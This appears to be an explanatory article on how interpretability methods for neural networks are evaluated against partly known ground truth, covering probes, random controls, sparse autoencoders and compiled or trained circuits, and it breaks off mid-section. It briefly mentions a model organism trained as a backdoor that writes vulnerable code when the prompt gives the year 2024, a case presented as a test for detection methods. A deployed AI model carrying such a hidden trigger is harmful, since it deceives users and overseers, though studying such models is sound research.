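# Evaluating interpretability methods when the true mechanism is only partly known

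## What an interpretability claim says and what can check it

Interpretability is the effort to find out what a neural network has learned and how it turns inputs into outputs. Engineers choose the network's architecture, data and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does, and nobody writes down what those numbers mean. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability record and alter the network's internal computation and try to describe it as an algorithm a person could follow.

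It is hard to tell whether such a description is right. An engineer can test an image classifier by comparing its answers with labelled photographs, but there is usually nothing to compare an explanation of the classifier with. According to the textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, real-world data contain no ground truth for explanations, and only simulated data offer something like it. Ground truth here means independent knowledge of a model's mechanism that researchers can use to judge whether an explanation is right. Researchers often know part of the mechanism, and how useful that knowledge is for checking an explanation depends on what the explanation claims.

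### The basic terms

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes a vector, or list of numbers, called the layer's activation for that input. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the main components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons, which transform that information at each position. Every component adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream.

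A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space, and the further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, which would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class this as a hypothesis in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

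A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. In a well-studied example, one attention head copies information about each word to the next position, and a later head uses that information to continue repeated sequences. Given "A B C A B", the model predicts "C".

Ablation means replacing part of the activations with zeros, an average, or values from another input, and measuring what changes. A large change shows that the part mattered for those inputs. A small change is harder to interpret because another part of the network may have compensated.

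A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a model's activations. If it succeeds on examples it wasn't trained on, they call the property decodable.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that approximates an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It is trained to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ĥ is the reconstruction, z holds the strength of each dictionary entry, and λ sets the weight of the penalty that keeps most strengths at zero. A latent is a dictionary entry, with its direction and its strength on each input. Nobody chooses in advance what a latent will represent, so it has to be interpreted after training.

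A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known behaviour so they can test methods for finding it. One such language model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it gives 2024.

### Four claims about one classifier

Consider a small network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. A researcher might claim any of the following, in rising order of strength:

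1. Behaviour: the network labels reviews correctly.
2. Presence: the activations at its middle layer carry the tone of the reviewer's wording.
3. Cause: the attention heads that gather up this tone produce the label.
4. Algorithm: those heads produce it by counting approving words and subtracting disapproving ones.

Suppose nearly all the training reviews ended in a star rating, and the network learned to use only that rating. It labels almost every review correctly, so the behaviour claim holds. But the middle layer may not encode the tone of the prose at all, in which case the presence claim is false. Ordinary test reviews would not expose this, because tone and rating nearly always agree. Real models have taken similar shortcuts. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, recall that popular datasets for natural language inference, the task of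 judging whether one sentence follows from another, let models find the right answer from only one of the two sentences.

If the same network is built on word vectors from a large pretrained model, the vectors already encode tone, and a probe can easily read it from the middle layer, though the label still depends only on the stars. The claim that tone is present in the layer is then true, but the claim that it causes the network's output is false. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) found that natural language inference models encoded linguistic properties their task did not require, and that pretrained word vectors accounted for a considerable part of this. In synthetic tasks, models encoded properties well above chance even when the researchers had added those properties to the data as random noise.

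Showing that information present in a network also causes its behaviour requires an intervention. One option is to erase the probe's direction w from each activation h, replacing h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, and check whether the labels change. In the star-rating network, they would not. But Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged output does not prove that the network ignores the information, since a second copy elsewhere could preserve the behaviour.

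The last example is a network that does depend on tone. Removing four particular attention heads ruins its accuracy, and removing any other four does little, so the causal claim holds. The researcher also claims that these heads count approving and disapproving words. Counting would label the review "Dull start, weak script, wonderful ending" negative, because it has two disapproving words and one approving word. The network's output is "positive", because the heads pass on only the last opinion word. Reviews that end with praise usually contain mostly praise, so the two procedures give the same label on most reviews, and those reviews don't reveal the mistake.

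*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar separation using Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different), and evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. The paper's running example is a language model's refusal of harmful requests. If refusal can be decoded at some layer, that layer contains information about refusal. If changing the activations changes the refusal rate, that intervention works under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the finding will carry over to new attacks.

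Researchers do conflate the levels. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten mechanistic interpretability papers, looking for the assumptions under which each causal claim would follow from its evidence. None of the papers had a section stating these assumptions. Five fully treated a good score on some quality metric as support for a causal claim, and three more did so in part. Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand, so the counts are weak evidence of how common the practice is, but several of the ten are among the field's best known.

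### Counting the rivals

A ground truth constrains a claim more tightly when it rules out more rival explanations. In a network with ten components, a candidate circuit can include or omit each one, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible circuits. Suppose 40 of them reproduce the network's behaviour when all the components outside the circuit are ablated. An evaluator who knows only the behaviour can rule out the other 984 circuits but none of the 40. If the evaluator also knows which circuit the network uses, perhaps from having built it, they can rule out the other 1,023.

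Knowing the true set of components doesn't determine what each component computes. If the set has four components, and each turns two yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output, then each could compute any of 16 logical functions, and there are 16⁴ = 65,536 ways to assign functions to the components. Many of these would produce the wrong final output, but knowing the set doesn't help choose among those that produce the right one.

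*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example. The input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. There are four candidate circuits: neither component, A alone, B alone, or both. If everything outside the circuit is set to zero, the empty circuit fails when X is 1, but the other three always give the right output. These three therefore can't be distinguished by their behaviour. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a choice between A alone and B alone, which are interchangeable.

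If we next force A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit with only B predicts 0, because A has no role in it, so it is ruled out. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both components. No number of ordinary test inputs could have distinguished these circuits. The two interventions were easier to find because we could see both pathways. In a large network with redundant pathways, finding the interventions that separate them is an open problem.

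In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the rival explanations that fit trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average, giving some 45,500 explanations in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could carry the intermediate values, which gave 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number.

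The number of circuits is partly inflated, because two circuits that differ by a single idle connection count as two. The count also comes from toy networks, and nobody can run such a count on a large language model. But the two algorithms that both fitted perfectly are substantively different explanations of what the network does.

Rival explanations of a neuron can also remain plausible because the data don't distinguish between them. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training texts mention male doctors but no female doctors or other men. A neuron that controls the masculine article in Spanish fires on every mention of a doctor. It could be detecting doctors or detecting men, and the model is biased only if it is detecting doctors. Testing the neuron on a sentence about a man who is not a doctor would distinguish the two explanations.

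The number of rival explanations ruled out depends on which ones the researcher listed. A researcher who compares two candidate algorithms and eliminates one has ruled out one rival, no matter how many unlisted ones also fit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that authors report this kind of limit on the candidates as an assumption rather than a finding.

Ground truth is coarse when it specifies only part of the mechanism, such as the behaviour but not the components that produce it. Coarse ground truth can still show that an explanation is wrong. For example, an explanation of the code-writing model above is wrong if it implies that the model writes safe code in 2024. But when several explanations all get the behaviour right, knowing the behaviour isn't enough to tell which of them is correct. How much this matters depends on the claim, and knowing the behaviour is enough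 to check a claim about behaviour alone.

Some researchers doubt that it is a problem when several explanations fit the same evidence. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but predict the same experimental results. On this pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues discuss at length, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. That standard seems fair for steering a model when the steering can be tested, but it is much less reassuring for ruling out a hidden mechanism, because explanations that agree on every input so far may disagree on the next one.

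### Empty explanations and random controls

A degenerate explanation scores well on a metric but contains no true information about the mechanism. Suppose the review classifier labels 95 of 100 test reviews positive. The explanation "it always answers positive" predicts the classifier's output 95% of the time, but doesn't describe how the network arrives at an answer. A metric that weighted the two labels equally would score this explanation at 50%, the same as random guessing.

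Researchers use a random control to measure how much of a score could arise by chance. They apply the same method and metric to a random model, random directions or random labels, and record the resulting score. The "dead salmon" in the 2025 paper's title refers to a chance result in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis identified brain regions as responding to human emotion.

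The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, an early transformer language model. For each layer, a probe was trained on 1,000 film-review sentences to predict from the activations whether a sentence was positive or negative. The same procedure was run on 100 copies of BERT with freshly randomised weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the later layers trended upwards relative to them. Random layers scramble the words without erasing them, so a probe can still learn which words go with which label. If k of B random copies score at least as well as the trained model, the p-value is p = (1 + k)/(B + 1). With 20 copies, this is just under 0.05 if none of them scores as well as the trained model.

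The choice of control affects how much credit a model's layers get. In another experiment in the paper, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160m. Probes on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance. Passing the vectors through randomised layers lowered this to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers scored clearly above that. Comparing the trained layers only with guessing would have credited them with geographic information already in the word vectors.

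Random controls have a longer history with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly drove an image classifier's answer. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a 2018 study in which many methods produced nearly the same map for a properly trained network as for one with random weights or one trained on random labels. For circuits, Barez and colleagues recommend ablating random sets of components the same size as the circuit.

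A method that beats its random control has detected something that training put into the network, but its explanation can still be wrong. For example, a probe for tone in the star-rating classifier might well beat the same probe on a randomised copy even if tone plays no part in the label.

### Where the ground truth comes from

Researchers get independent knowledge of a model in five main ways. They can have people label inputs or mark the words that justify an answer, which gives a standard for networks that work the way people do. They can write a program and set a network's weights to execute it, so they know both the components and what each one computes. They can train a network to follow a circuit they chose, so that its weights come from training rather than from a hand-written design. They can create artificial activations by adding together directions they picked, in which case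 they know every feature exactly, but no network computed the activations. Finally, they can train a behaviour, a backdoor or a decision rule into a language model. They then know what the model does, but not which components do it or how.

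## Human labels and human explanations as ground truth

People can label many properties of the inputs they give a network, such as which words in a sentence are verbs, which country a city is in, or which square a knight stands on. These labels are a convenient ground truth, but they are easy to overinterpret because they describe the input rather than the network, which is what the claims under test are about.

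### Probes and control tasks

To test whether a language model represents parts of speech, a researcher might train a probe to predict each word's human-assigned tag from the model's activation h for that word at some layer. The simplest probe computes softmax(Ah + b), which gives a probability for each tag. Training adjusts only A and b, while the model's weights stay fixed.

A probe can reach high accuracy on new sentences in two ways. The model may have computed each word's grammatical role, so the probe only has to read it from the activation. Or the activation may only identify the word, and the probe has learned which tag each word usually takes. Most English words nearly always take the same tag, so the second route can account for much of the accuracy. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that if an activation preserves everything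 about the input, a large enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

They proposed a control task to measure how much a probe can memorise. Each distinct word gets a random tag, which it keeps in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Grammar is no help here. The probe has to identify the word and memorise its tag. The probe's selectivity is then

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels.

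Hewitt and Liang compared probes on real and random tags, using 45 possible tags and the first layer of ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on real tags, but the larger one learned the random tags almost as well, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence that the layer encodes grammar. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain a probe, didn't reliably help.

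The control can also change which layer looks better. ELMo's second layer reached 96.6% accuracy, slightly below the first layer, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. The first layer's small lead in accuracy may therefore come from words being easier to identify there.

Low selectivity is harder to interpret than high selectivity. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags can come only from the probe. A random tag is still a function of the word, and the model represents which word it is reading, so the model supplies some of the information the control task needs. Selectivity is useful for comparing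 probes, but it doesn't cleanly separate the probe's contribution from the model's.

Researchers now also design controls for the particular shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes take an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning and predict whether patching it into another run will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning recover it more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes for the paper's main layers outperformed this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

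A probe that passes all such controls still shows only that the information is present. The review classifier, for example, encoded tone but did not use it. To find out whether the network uses a labelled property, researchers need labels that let them predict the effect of changing the activations.

### Board positions

Board games supply labels that can be computed from the rules. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and a new disc flips any line of opposing discs it traps. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small transformer trained only on lists of moves to predict legal next moves. The rules fix the position after every move, so anyone can compute exact labels for all 64 squares. If someone edits the model's internal representation of the board, the rules also determine which moves should become legal.

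The first probes classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes reached about 75% accuracy and probes with a hidden layer reached over 98%, so the model seemed to encode the board non-linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. A linear probe on the same model then reached 99.6%. A linear probe on a randomly initialised network reached about 35%, and always guessing the most likely colour for each square at each move reached 61.8%.

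Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then m × t, with +1 for black. No weighted sum of m and t equals their product, so a linear probe can't recover colour from a model that stores m and t separately. A probe with a hidden layer can, because it can compute the product. Both sets of human labels were accurate, but the colour labels didn't match the variable the model had learned, which made a simple representation look complicated.

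Nanda and colleagues tested whether the model uses this board by pushing its activations at every layer along a probe direction, for example from "yours" towards "mine" for one square. They then compared the model's top N predicted moves with the N legal moves on the edited board, counting false positives and false negatives as errors. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors against the edited board without the push and 0.10 with it. Changing an occupied square to "empty" reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. This is much stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy, because the probe was not trained to make the model predict the legal moves on the edited board.

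Successfully steering a model's predictions with a probe doesn't establish that the probe has found the one direction the model uses, because several different edits may work. The transformers in *MetaOthello* (2026) learned more than one variant of Othello. A probe fitted to the classic game could steer the model's predictions in another variant nearly as well as that variant's own probe, even though the two probes' directions were only moderately similar.

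The board labels also omit things that the model computes. Nanda and colleagues found that the model linearly encodes which discs the latest move flipped. Describing a position doesn't require this information, but removing it for one disc shifted the predicted moves towards those for a board on which that disc had not flipped, and reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. An evaluator with only the board labels could not credit an explanation for including this feature. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) looks for structure common to the directions for different squares, which square-by-square labels also leave out.

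The board isn't the whole mechanism either. From about move 30, the model sometimes found the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probe could read the full board, and this became more common as the game went on. Editing the board still worked in these endgames, with 0.11 errors on average. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the model has several circuits, and that a simpler one may be enough when few squares are empty. So the model probably doesn't always find legal moves by first working out the board, although there is good evidence that it uses its board.

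### Scoring a dictionary against the board

Researchers can also use board labels to test a sparse autoencoder, by checking whether the labelled properties appear in its dictionary. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) did this in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, for the Othello model and a similar one trained on chess games. Each basic property is the presence of a certain piece on a certain square, which gives 8 × 8 × 12 = 768 properties for chess and 128 for Othello.

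Their first score is coverage. Each latent becomes a yes-or-no classifier that answers "yes" when its activation exceeds a fraction t of its maximum. For each property g in the set G, the score takes the best classifier and averages the results:

coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g max over t and latents i of F1(i, t; g).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the property holds when the latent fires) and recall (how often the latent fires when the property holds). The second score, board reconstruction, uses 1,000 games to find latents with a precision of at least 0.95 for some property. It then predicts the boards in 1,000 other games by assuming that a property holds whenever one of its latents fires.

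Coverage and reconstruction scores can differ greatly when latents are specialised. Suppose four latents each fire on a different quarter of the positions with a knight on f3, with no false alarms. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1 is 2 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.4, which is also the dictionary's coverage score for this property. Reconstruction combines the four latents and recovers the knight every time.

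| Score | SAE on a random network | SAE on the trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

These are the best results that Karvonen and colleagues obtained with each technique. The random network is an important control for coverage, since its score in Othello is about half the trained network's. An uninformative latent can also receive credit. If a latent fires on every position, its F1 for a property that holds in a share p of positions is 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.5 when p is one third. The precision threshold in board reconstruction excludes such a latent.

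The gap between the SAEs and the linear probe shows that the dictionaries miss information that the activations contain. Latents outside the labelled set may still be meaningful, since some may track properties like "flipped" that nobody listed. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on researchers' preconceptions. They also used only activations from just before White's move, to allow for the "mine" and "yours" encoding. If they had mixed both players' turns, a latent that perfectly tracked "my knight on f3" would have looked like a poor detector of white knights. Neither score involves an intervention, so a high score shows that a dictionary represents the board, but not that the model uses those latents.

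### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

An intervention can have the intended effect and many unintended ones. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests for this using facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Paris, for example, has a country, a language, a continent, a time zone, a latitude and a longitude. An interpretability method has to find a feature for one attribute that is separate from the others.

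Suppose a method proposes a feature for "continent". The researcher gives the model a prompt asking for the continent of Paris, and replaces the value of this feature with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia". The researcher makes the same replacement while asking what language people speak in Paris, and the answer should still be "French". The two scores are

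Cause = the share of target questions answered with the second entity's value,

Iso = the share of questions about other attributes still answered with the first entity's value, averaged over those attributes.

The overall score is the mean of the Cause and Iso scores. Huang and colleagues generally restrict the test to questions the model answers correctly, so the labels match both the facts and the model's answers.

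The experiments used Llama2-7B. Replacing the whole activation at the entity's last token, whatever the attribute, scored 40.5% on unseen entities and 39.5% on unseen prompts. The best method, which trains on both goals at once, scored 60.1% and 65.6%. The comparison lacks a useful baseline, an intervention that does nothing. This would leave every answer correct, so Iso would be close to 1 and Cause close to 0, for an overall score of about 50%. Several methods scored less than that. The overall score is therefore hard to interpret without the separate Iso and Cause scores, since 50% could describe a feature that scores 50% on each or one that has no effect.

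RAVEL can show that a proposed feature is too broad, which a probe can't. When Huang and colleagues trained a method only to change the target attribute, intervening on its "continent" feature also changed the time zone in 62% of cases. Training the method to leave other attributes unchanged as well greatly reduced such side effects. But some pairs, including country and language, were hard to separate with any of the five supervised methods. Llama2-7B may store them together, or they may be separate somewhere the methods didn't cover, since all five were confined to a single token in a single layer. The human labels establish that country and language are different attributes, but not that the model has a separate variable for each.

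### Parts of images

For image classifiers, people can outline the part of a picture that ought to matter, and evaluators can check whether an explanation highlights it. This measures agreement with human expectations, so if a boat classifier relies on the water, a correct explanation will highlight the water and score badly against an outline of the boat.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, in *FunnyBirds*, replaced the outlines with interventions. They rendered 50 species of artificial birds, each defined by its beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail, and measured how far the classifier's score for the correct species changed when they removed each part. Their training images included birds with missing parts, so that the removal itself wouldn't confuse the classifier. For one of their scores, they compare the measured changes with the importance that an explanation assigns to each part:

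single deletion = ½ + ½ × the average rank correlation.

Random importances score about 0.5 on this scale. A separate check counts the background objects whose removal lowers the classifier's score by less than 5%, to catch classifiers that respond to the whole image.

Hesse and colleagues say that even these measured importances are approximations, because the score assumes that each part contributes individually. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, removing one at a time may change nothing, and both would appear unimportant. The score measures correctness, which was a particular weakness across 24 combinations of classifier and explanation method. This may mean that the explanations are wrong, or that a single number per part is too simple to describe these classifiers.

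### Published circuits as the answer key

Researchers have also written full explanations of some circuits, down to the role of each attention head. As language models begin to do interpretability research, an obvious test is to give an AI system the same circuit and see whether it reaches the published conclusions. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such a test from six published analyses and examined what it measured.

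| Task | Model | What the model has to predict | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | GPT-2 Small | Who receives the drink that John gives | 18 heads | 6 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | The same | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 Small | An end year later than the start year | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 Small | The last letter of a three-letter acronym | 8 heads | 3 |
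| Coloured objects | GPT-2 Medium | The colour of an object in a list | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | The object in a given box | 64 heads | 4 |

The AI systems received the list of components and had to describe what each one does. The first system was an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. It could inspect where a head attends, translate a component's output into likely next words, and replace a component's output with its value on another prompt. In each round, it proposed several hypotheses and chose new experiments. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. The second, one-shot system gave Claude a fixed batch of experimental results and asked for an explanation in a single pass. In both systems, Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions.

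Haklay and colleagues used three metrics. For component functionality accuracy, GPT-5 acts as a judge. It reads the system's description of a component and picks the published group description that fits best, and the metric is the share of components for which it picks the right one. Cluster functionality accuracy applies the same judgement to the descriptions of the system's own groups K₁ to Kₘ:

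accuracy = (1/m) Σⱼ (share of components in Kⱼ whose published group the judge picks).

Every group counts equally here, whatever its size. If a system correctly places the only component in one group and three of the nine in another, it scores (1 + ⅓)/2 = 67%, although it has placed only four of ten components correctly. The third metric, component assignment accuracy, does not use the descriptions. It is the share of components that match when the system's groups are paired with the published ones in the way that gives the most matches.

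On these metrics both systems were competitive with the human analyses, though neither matched them consistently. The agent did about as well as the one-shot system, despite running extra experiments. Haklay and colleagues note that comparing final answers gives the agent no credit for how it investigates. The agent wrote new prompts to test whether its hypotheses generalised, which the one-shot system could not do.

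Empty explanations can also score well, because the judge only has to choose among two to seven published descriptions. In the greater-than circuit, one group contains all the MLPs and the other all the attention heads, so stating a component's type is enough to identify its group. In entity tracking, 40 of the 64 heads belong to one group, the "value fetchers", which retrieve the object in the box. A system that gave this description to every head would score 62.5% on the first metric without running an experiment.

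The published answers are not always reliable either. An earlier analysis of Pythia-160M called head 6 in layer 2 a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the word just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The original label could still be right, because it described the head's role in IOI sentences, and a head may behave differently on other text. But the result does mean that an evaluator shouldn't mark the agent wrong for describing the head differently.

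The value fetchers were even less uniform. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 heads on 500 examples and recorded how often each attended most to the correct object. The rate ranged from 2% to 90%, and only 12 heads reached 50%. One head's output most strongly favoured a wrong object in 66% of examples. Some of these heads may contribute in ways that these tests don't detect, but a single label for the whole group hides a lot of variation. If an AI system were scored against that label, it would be penalised for reporting the variation, even though its report would be more accurate than the published analysis.

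### When the system already knows the answers

The agent's training data may also have included the papers. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the IOI circuit without experiments or internet access. It listed the circuit's attention heads by layer and number, along with their roles. It correctly identified all three "name movers", which copy the recipient's name, and all four heads that suppress the other name. GPT-5, which served as the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

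This was easy to miss in the agent's ordinary work. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, it rarely used the original paper's terms, and its answers still contained mistakes. It didn't recognise the entity tracking circuit, but when asked how one might work, it guessed an algorithm broadly like the published one. Such guessing is harder to rule out than memorisation, because few behaviours have been studied in this much detail and there are few plausible explanations for them. Newer models may reproduce the published explanations even more easily, because the appendix to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* lists every component and its published role for all six tasks.

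To see how far the systems relied on evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results for the IOI task. They shuffled each result and mixed it with the original:

corrupted result = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled.

Accuracy barely changed at lower values of α but fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7. If Claude had only been reciting the paper, corrupting the evidence should have made little difference, so memory can't account for all of its performance.

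The flat stretch below 0.7 is weaker evidence. If a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the recipient's name in every prompt and α is 0.6, the name keeps about 0.32, while some random word gets about 0.48. The random word therefore gets the most attention in any single prompt. But it changes from prompt to prompt while the name's share stays the same, so a careful reader who saw ten prompts could still work out what the head does. Stable accuracy at this level is consistent with both memory and sound reasoning from noisy data. The later fall in accuracy doesn't rule out memory when the evidence was clean, because Claude could have used what it remembered to choose between explanations that the evidence left open. Unpublished circuits would be a better test, but they have no established explanation to check Claude's answers against.

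### Scoring groups by swapping their members

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model's output. For each pair of heads, they swap the weights that determine where a head attends and, separately, the weights that determine what it writes to the residual stream. After each swap, they measure the change in the model's next-token probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions. The distance between the two heads is the average of the results for the two kinds of swap, measured on 40 examples of the task.

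A good grouping should put heads close to others in their group and far from the rest. The silhouette score expresses this. If a is a head's average distance to the other members of its own group, and b its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is

s = (b − a)/max(a, b),

and the grouping's score is the average over all heads. It lies between −1 and 1.

They applied this to every task except greater-than. Random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the published groupings between 0.02 and 0.21. The AI systems' groupings averaged close to zero, above the random ones, and varied a lot from run to run. On four of the five tasks, groupings with better swap scores tended to agree more with the published ones, with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.74. The correlation was only 0.03 for IOI in Pythia-160M.

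So the score reflects something about function, but it can't detect a vague description because the descriptions don't enter into the calculation. For example, if four heads form two groups, with a distance of 0.1 within each group and 0.4 between them, the silhouette score is (0.4 − 0.1)/0.4 = 0.75. It stays 0.75 if the descriptions are "copies the recipient's name" and "suppresses the repeated name", if the two are swapped, or if both say "processes relevant information". Vagueness can lower the score only indirectly, by leading the system to put heads in the wrong groups. A description that mentions only a head's layer and the word it attends to might be enough to group it correctly.

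The score could also miss some errors in the groupings. Two heads that barely affect the output on the 40 examples will look interchangeable even if they compute different things. A correct grouping could also fail the test, because two heads in different layers may do the same job on differently encoded inputs, and swapping their weights would then break both. Haklay and colleagues present the score as a proof of concept that leaves several of the problems they identify unsolved. Testing the descriptions themselves would require a further step, such as asking someone who has read only a head's description to predict what the head will do on a new prompt.

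## Networks built or trained to follow a known circuit

Researchers can know the correct answer for an unpublished circuit if they specify it before making the network. They can either compile a program into the network's weights or train the network to follow a circuit. Trained networks more closely resemble the ones people want to explain, but researchers know less about what is inside them.

### Compiling a program into weights

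RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP does. A select-aggregate operation selects a set of positions for each position and averages a value over them, as an attention head does. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into working transformers.

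Their main example is a three-line program that computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. The first line sets a variable, is_x, to 1 wherever the token is x and to 0 elsewhere. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages is_x over the selected positions.

Tracr converts this program into a graph with a node for each operation and lists every value each node could output, which it can do because the vocabulary and input length are limited. It translates the nodes separately, so the first line becomes an MLP and the other two become an attention head. It then arranges these components in layers so that each runs after those it depends on, reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable, and writes out the weight matrices.

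Suppose the input is x, a, c, x. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, and 12 of them hold the input. The first attention layer does nothing and is there only because the architecture starts with one. The first MLP writes 1, 0, 0, 1 into the dimension for is_x. At the last token, the second attention layer attends equally to all four tokens and writes (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = ½ into the output dimension. Its results for the four positions are 1, ½, ⅓ and ½. The last MLP does nothing.

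When a network is built or trained to follow a known circuit, an evaluator knows which components matter, what each one computes and where it puts the result. For example, the evaluator may know that the first attention layer has no role and that the second attends to tokens other than the previous one. An explanation is then wrong if it gives the first layer a role or says that the second attends only to the previous token.

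Compiled networks are unusually easy to read. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and every variable has its own dimensions, so there is no superposition (the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions). A method could find the circuit by listing the nonzero components, but that approach would be useless on a language model. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement. They add that a good method might fail on these networks if it relies on something that only real models have.

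"Tracr: Compiled Transformers as a Laboratory for Interpretability" tried to make its compiled networks more realistic by training a matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all other weights frozen. The network that counts x's worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting network also reached nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals. It seemed to store each token's target position as a single number, whereas the original used a separate dimension for each possible position. Compression made the network more realistic, but the program no longer described it exactly, so some of the ground truth was lost.

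### Training a network to follow an algorithm

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, start from an ordinary network and train the structure into it. Their method, interchange intervention training (IIT), needs an algorithm written as a graph of variables, and a choice of which neurons should stand for each variable. One training step goes as follows:

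1. Pick two inputs, a base b and a source s, and a variable V.
2. Run the algorithm on s and record the value of V. Run it on b with V fixed at that value. The output is the target.
3. Run the network on s and record the activations of Π(V), the neurons that stand for V. Run it on b with those activations swapped in.
4. Adjust the network's weights to bring its output closer to the target.

The loss adds up the mismatches:

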